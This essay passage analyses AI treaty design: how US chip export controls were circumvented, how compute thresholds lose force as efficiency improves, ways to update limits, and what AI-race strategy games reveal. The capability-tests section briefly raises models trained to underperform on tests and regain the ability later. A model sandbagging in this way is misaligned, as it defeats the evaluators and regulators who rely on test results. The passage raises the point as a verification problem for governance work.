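The first rules came out on 7 October 2022 and also covered chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*. They restricted a powerful chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met that threshold, so within about a month the company was offering China the A800, a nearly identical chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

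A year later the Commerce Department dropped the test of link speed. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the department instead used performance density, a measure of a chip's performance relative to its size, and required sellers to give notice of some chips in a "gray zone" below the limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, making it useful for inference. Chinese companies had also stockpiled chips. The internet company Tencent told investors in November 2023 that it had enough for a couple more generations of its AI model.

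The controls on memory followed in December 2024. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that earlier hardware controls had concentrated on processors. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for companies that make and package chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the same month, limited computing capacity for dozens of countries that were neither adversaries of the United States nor among its closest allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

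Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. The analyst Dylan Patel claimed on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

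The rule released on 16 November 2026 addresses this practice. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

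The rule addresses some ways of getting round it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule counts linked data centres together and can apply to chips already installed abroad. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies.

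Substitution still seems possible, since a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres, provided the sites did not share work. That would not help much with one large training run, but it could support a lot of inference. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those social media companies use, although the same chips can train other models.

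Lawyers disagree with the government about whether the earlier rentals were legal. The Commerce Department now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. The same rental could therefore be legal substitution or a violation, depending on the reading. SALT I had a standing commission in which the two sides could discuss such questions privately, and an AI treaty would need something similar.

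The United States has also loosened its controls. Trump allowed sales of the H200, a chip far above the 2023 limits, and Bessent said in November that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne. If China succeeds, the controls will have helped create an industry that the United States cannot restrict.

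Some of this experience applies to a negotiated limit. When a limit is numerical, engineers know exactly what to design. Nvidia took about a month to offer a chip that complied with the 2022 rule, while the Commerce Department didn't change the rule for a year. Clear restrictions on rentals came about three years after the 2023 revision. The same engineers could design chips to fit a treaty's limit, and the parties would have to agree on every change to it.

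China, though, had no reason to help the United States enforce controls designed to hold China back. If it had accepted a limit in return for American restraint, it would have some reason to police its own companies, because it could lose the deal over their conduct. Adaptation might then be slower, but SALT I shows that even willing signatories use the options a treaty leaves open.

### How a compute threshold ages

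If a limit is *L* and training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run at the limit achieves what once took L × gᵗ. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the results are:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent after two years (FLOP) | Equivalent after four years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 8.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

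The threefold rate, which Scher and colleagues also cite, is close to a widely used estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. A sixfold rate is slightly above that range, but it is sensible to plan for because AI models have since begun to do some of the research.

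A single rate may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) combines small experiments with published results and explains less than a hundredfold of an estimated 22,000-fold improvement over the same period. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If this is right, a strict limit might stay effective for longer than a loose one, because it would keep developers from the scale at which new methods help most. Both papers measure how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous they are.

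A state could comply with a training limit that is kept up to date with efficiency gains and still get more capable AI every year by using more computing power for inference. Daley notes that letting a reasoning model run for longer can add new capabilities without another training run.

### Four ways to keep a limit current

To keep a limit relevant as efficiency improves, negotiators could write the expected gain into the treaty and cut the limit by a factor of three each year. After three years the limit would be 27 times lower, which would be about 4.5 times stricter than intended if the true gain were at the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, or 5.4 times looser if it were at the high end. Developers would also have a reason to start their largest runs just before each reduction. The limit would also become harder to verify, because after four years the number of chips that could break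 it in a year would have fallen from 8,000 to about 100, which inspectors would struggle to find.

The Montreal Protocol lets states speed up its schedule without negotiating a new treaty. Two thirds of the parties, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, can tighten the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds everyone. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each country can decline to ratify. An AI treaty could likewise let its parties lower a training limit by vote but require ratification to extend the treaty to inference. The United States and China would probably accept such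 votes only if neither could be outvoted.

Capability tests would track a model's danger more closely than compute thresholds do. A treaty might restrict any model that can give substantial help in designing a pathogen, however little compute it used. But testers need a trained model, and someone may have copied it before they test it. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the test and restore the ability later. States would have to renegotiate over each new test, because a state whose models excelled at cyberattacks would prefer to test for something else. Tests are more useful alongside a compute threshold that determines which models need testing.

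A technical body with delegated power could adjust limits in response to evidence instead of on a fixed schedule. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to their thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and want few parties to have to approve a change. This makes changes faster, but a government that expects to lose under a lower threshold will not see the question as technical, so the political dispute moves to who the officials are and how much authority they have.

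The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial model for an AI treaty. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, and it has more specific lists that govern declarations and inspections. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the broad ban already covered it, but the lists did not. Members agreed to add Novichoks in November 2019, the first change to the lists since 1997. An AI treaty could similarly combine a broad ban on evading its purpose with detailed thresholds that a council updates. The broad ban would discourage governments from switching to methods the thresholds don't cover, though the parties would often dispute whether a new method was evasion or ordinary progress.

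An expiry date forces the parties to reconsider the whole agreement. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for renewal in 1995, after 25 years, states without nuclear weapons used the decision to obtain a promise that negotiators would complete a test ban by 1996. The members then extended the treaty indefinitely, so those states lost this leverage. If an AI treaty had an expiry date, the state that had advanced most since signing could likewise use it to demand better terms.

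The right length for a pause also depends on how fast the parties add chips. The limit of about 19 months in Gan's main example assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. If each side legally bought enough chips to double it every three months, cooperation would last only 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to 31.8 months. If both countries committed to the same safety research, cooperation would be more valuable and would last 25.5 months. The exact durations depend on assumed payoffs, but they suggest that a pause should also limit chip purchases or have early reviews.

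Short-term agreements do not replace inspection. If a state has an undetected programme when a six-month agreement expires, the others may renew the agreement and give the programme six more months.

These remedies also differ in what happens when the parties cannot agree:

| Remedy | Result if the parties cannot agree on a change | Who benefits from deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reductions | The limit keeps falling | States that want a stricter limit |
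| Capability tests | The old tests stay in use | Developers whose new abilities the tests miss |
| Technical body | The body decides | States with most influence over it |
| Expiry date | The limit ends | States that want to resume racing |

The best design for a compute threshold seems to be scheduled reductions that a council can vote to pause. States that want to relax the limit would have to win a vote each time, whereas if the limit had an expiry date, they could wait for it to lapse. Having to win these votes could make a leading state refuse to sign, so negotiators might have to begin with small reductions.

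### What players do in strategy exercises

Strategy exercises let researchers watch people respond to rivals and rules before a real agreement exists. The most extensive published record covers "Intelligence Rising", a role-playing game about the race to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though games at conferences had 20 to 60.

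Players divide into four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep their actions secret. If the teams have agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator may ask each team privately whether it will comply. Defection is harder if the teams have put more effort into verification.

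Only a few games produced such an agreement, and usually at least one team with substantial AI research resources broke it. Late negotiations tended to fail because the players had too little time. Teams stole AI models or research secrets in almost every game, but rarely prioritized auditing AI companies. Governments mostly reacted to problems that earlier technology had caused. The losing side often attacked to stop its rival from deploying the most advanced AI. No team delayed deploying that AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators almost always offered the choice. Games went better when states built trust early and agreed on thorough verification.

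These games are weak evidence about how often real governments would cheat. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They completed reports on only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked in AI or were training to do so, and most came from Europe or North America, so Western players often had to imagine how Chinese leaders would behave. The designers also deliberately made AI progress fast and gave teams conditions for winning.

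The fixed ending is a particular problem because players have no future cooperation to lose in the last turn, which gives them more reason to cheat even if they would keep a longer agreement. The games may therefore exaggerate defection in general but still be a fair guide to it in a race that one side expects to win permanently.

Other exercises provide less evidence on this question. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), but it used them mainly to develop the story and did not set out to measure how often agreements survive.

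A better test of revision clauses would start after the players have signed an agreement. Researchers could give some groups a fixed compute limit and others a falling one, then introduce a sudden gain in efficiency and see which groups change the limit, keep it or leave the agreement. The players should include officials who have negotiated for the United States and China, and none of the players should know which round is the last.
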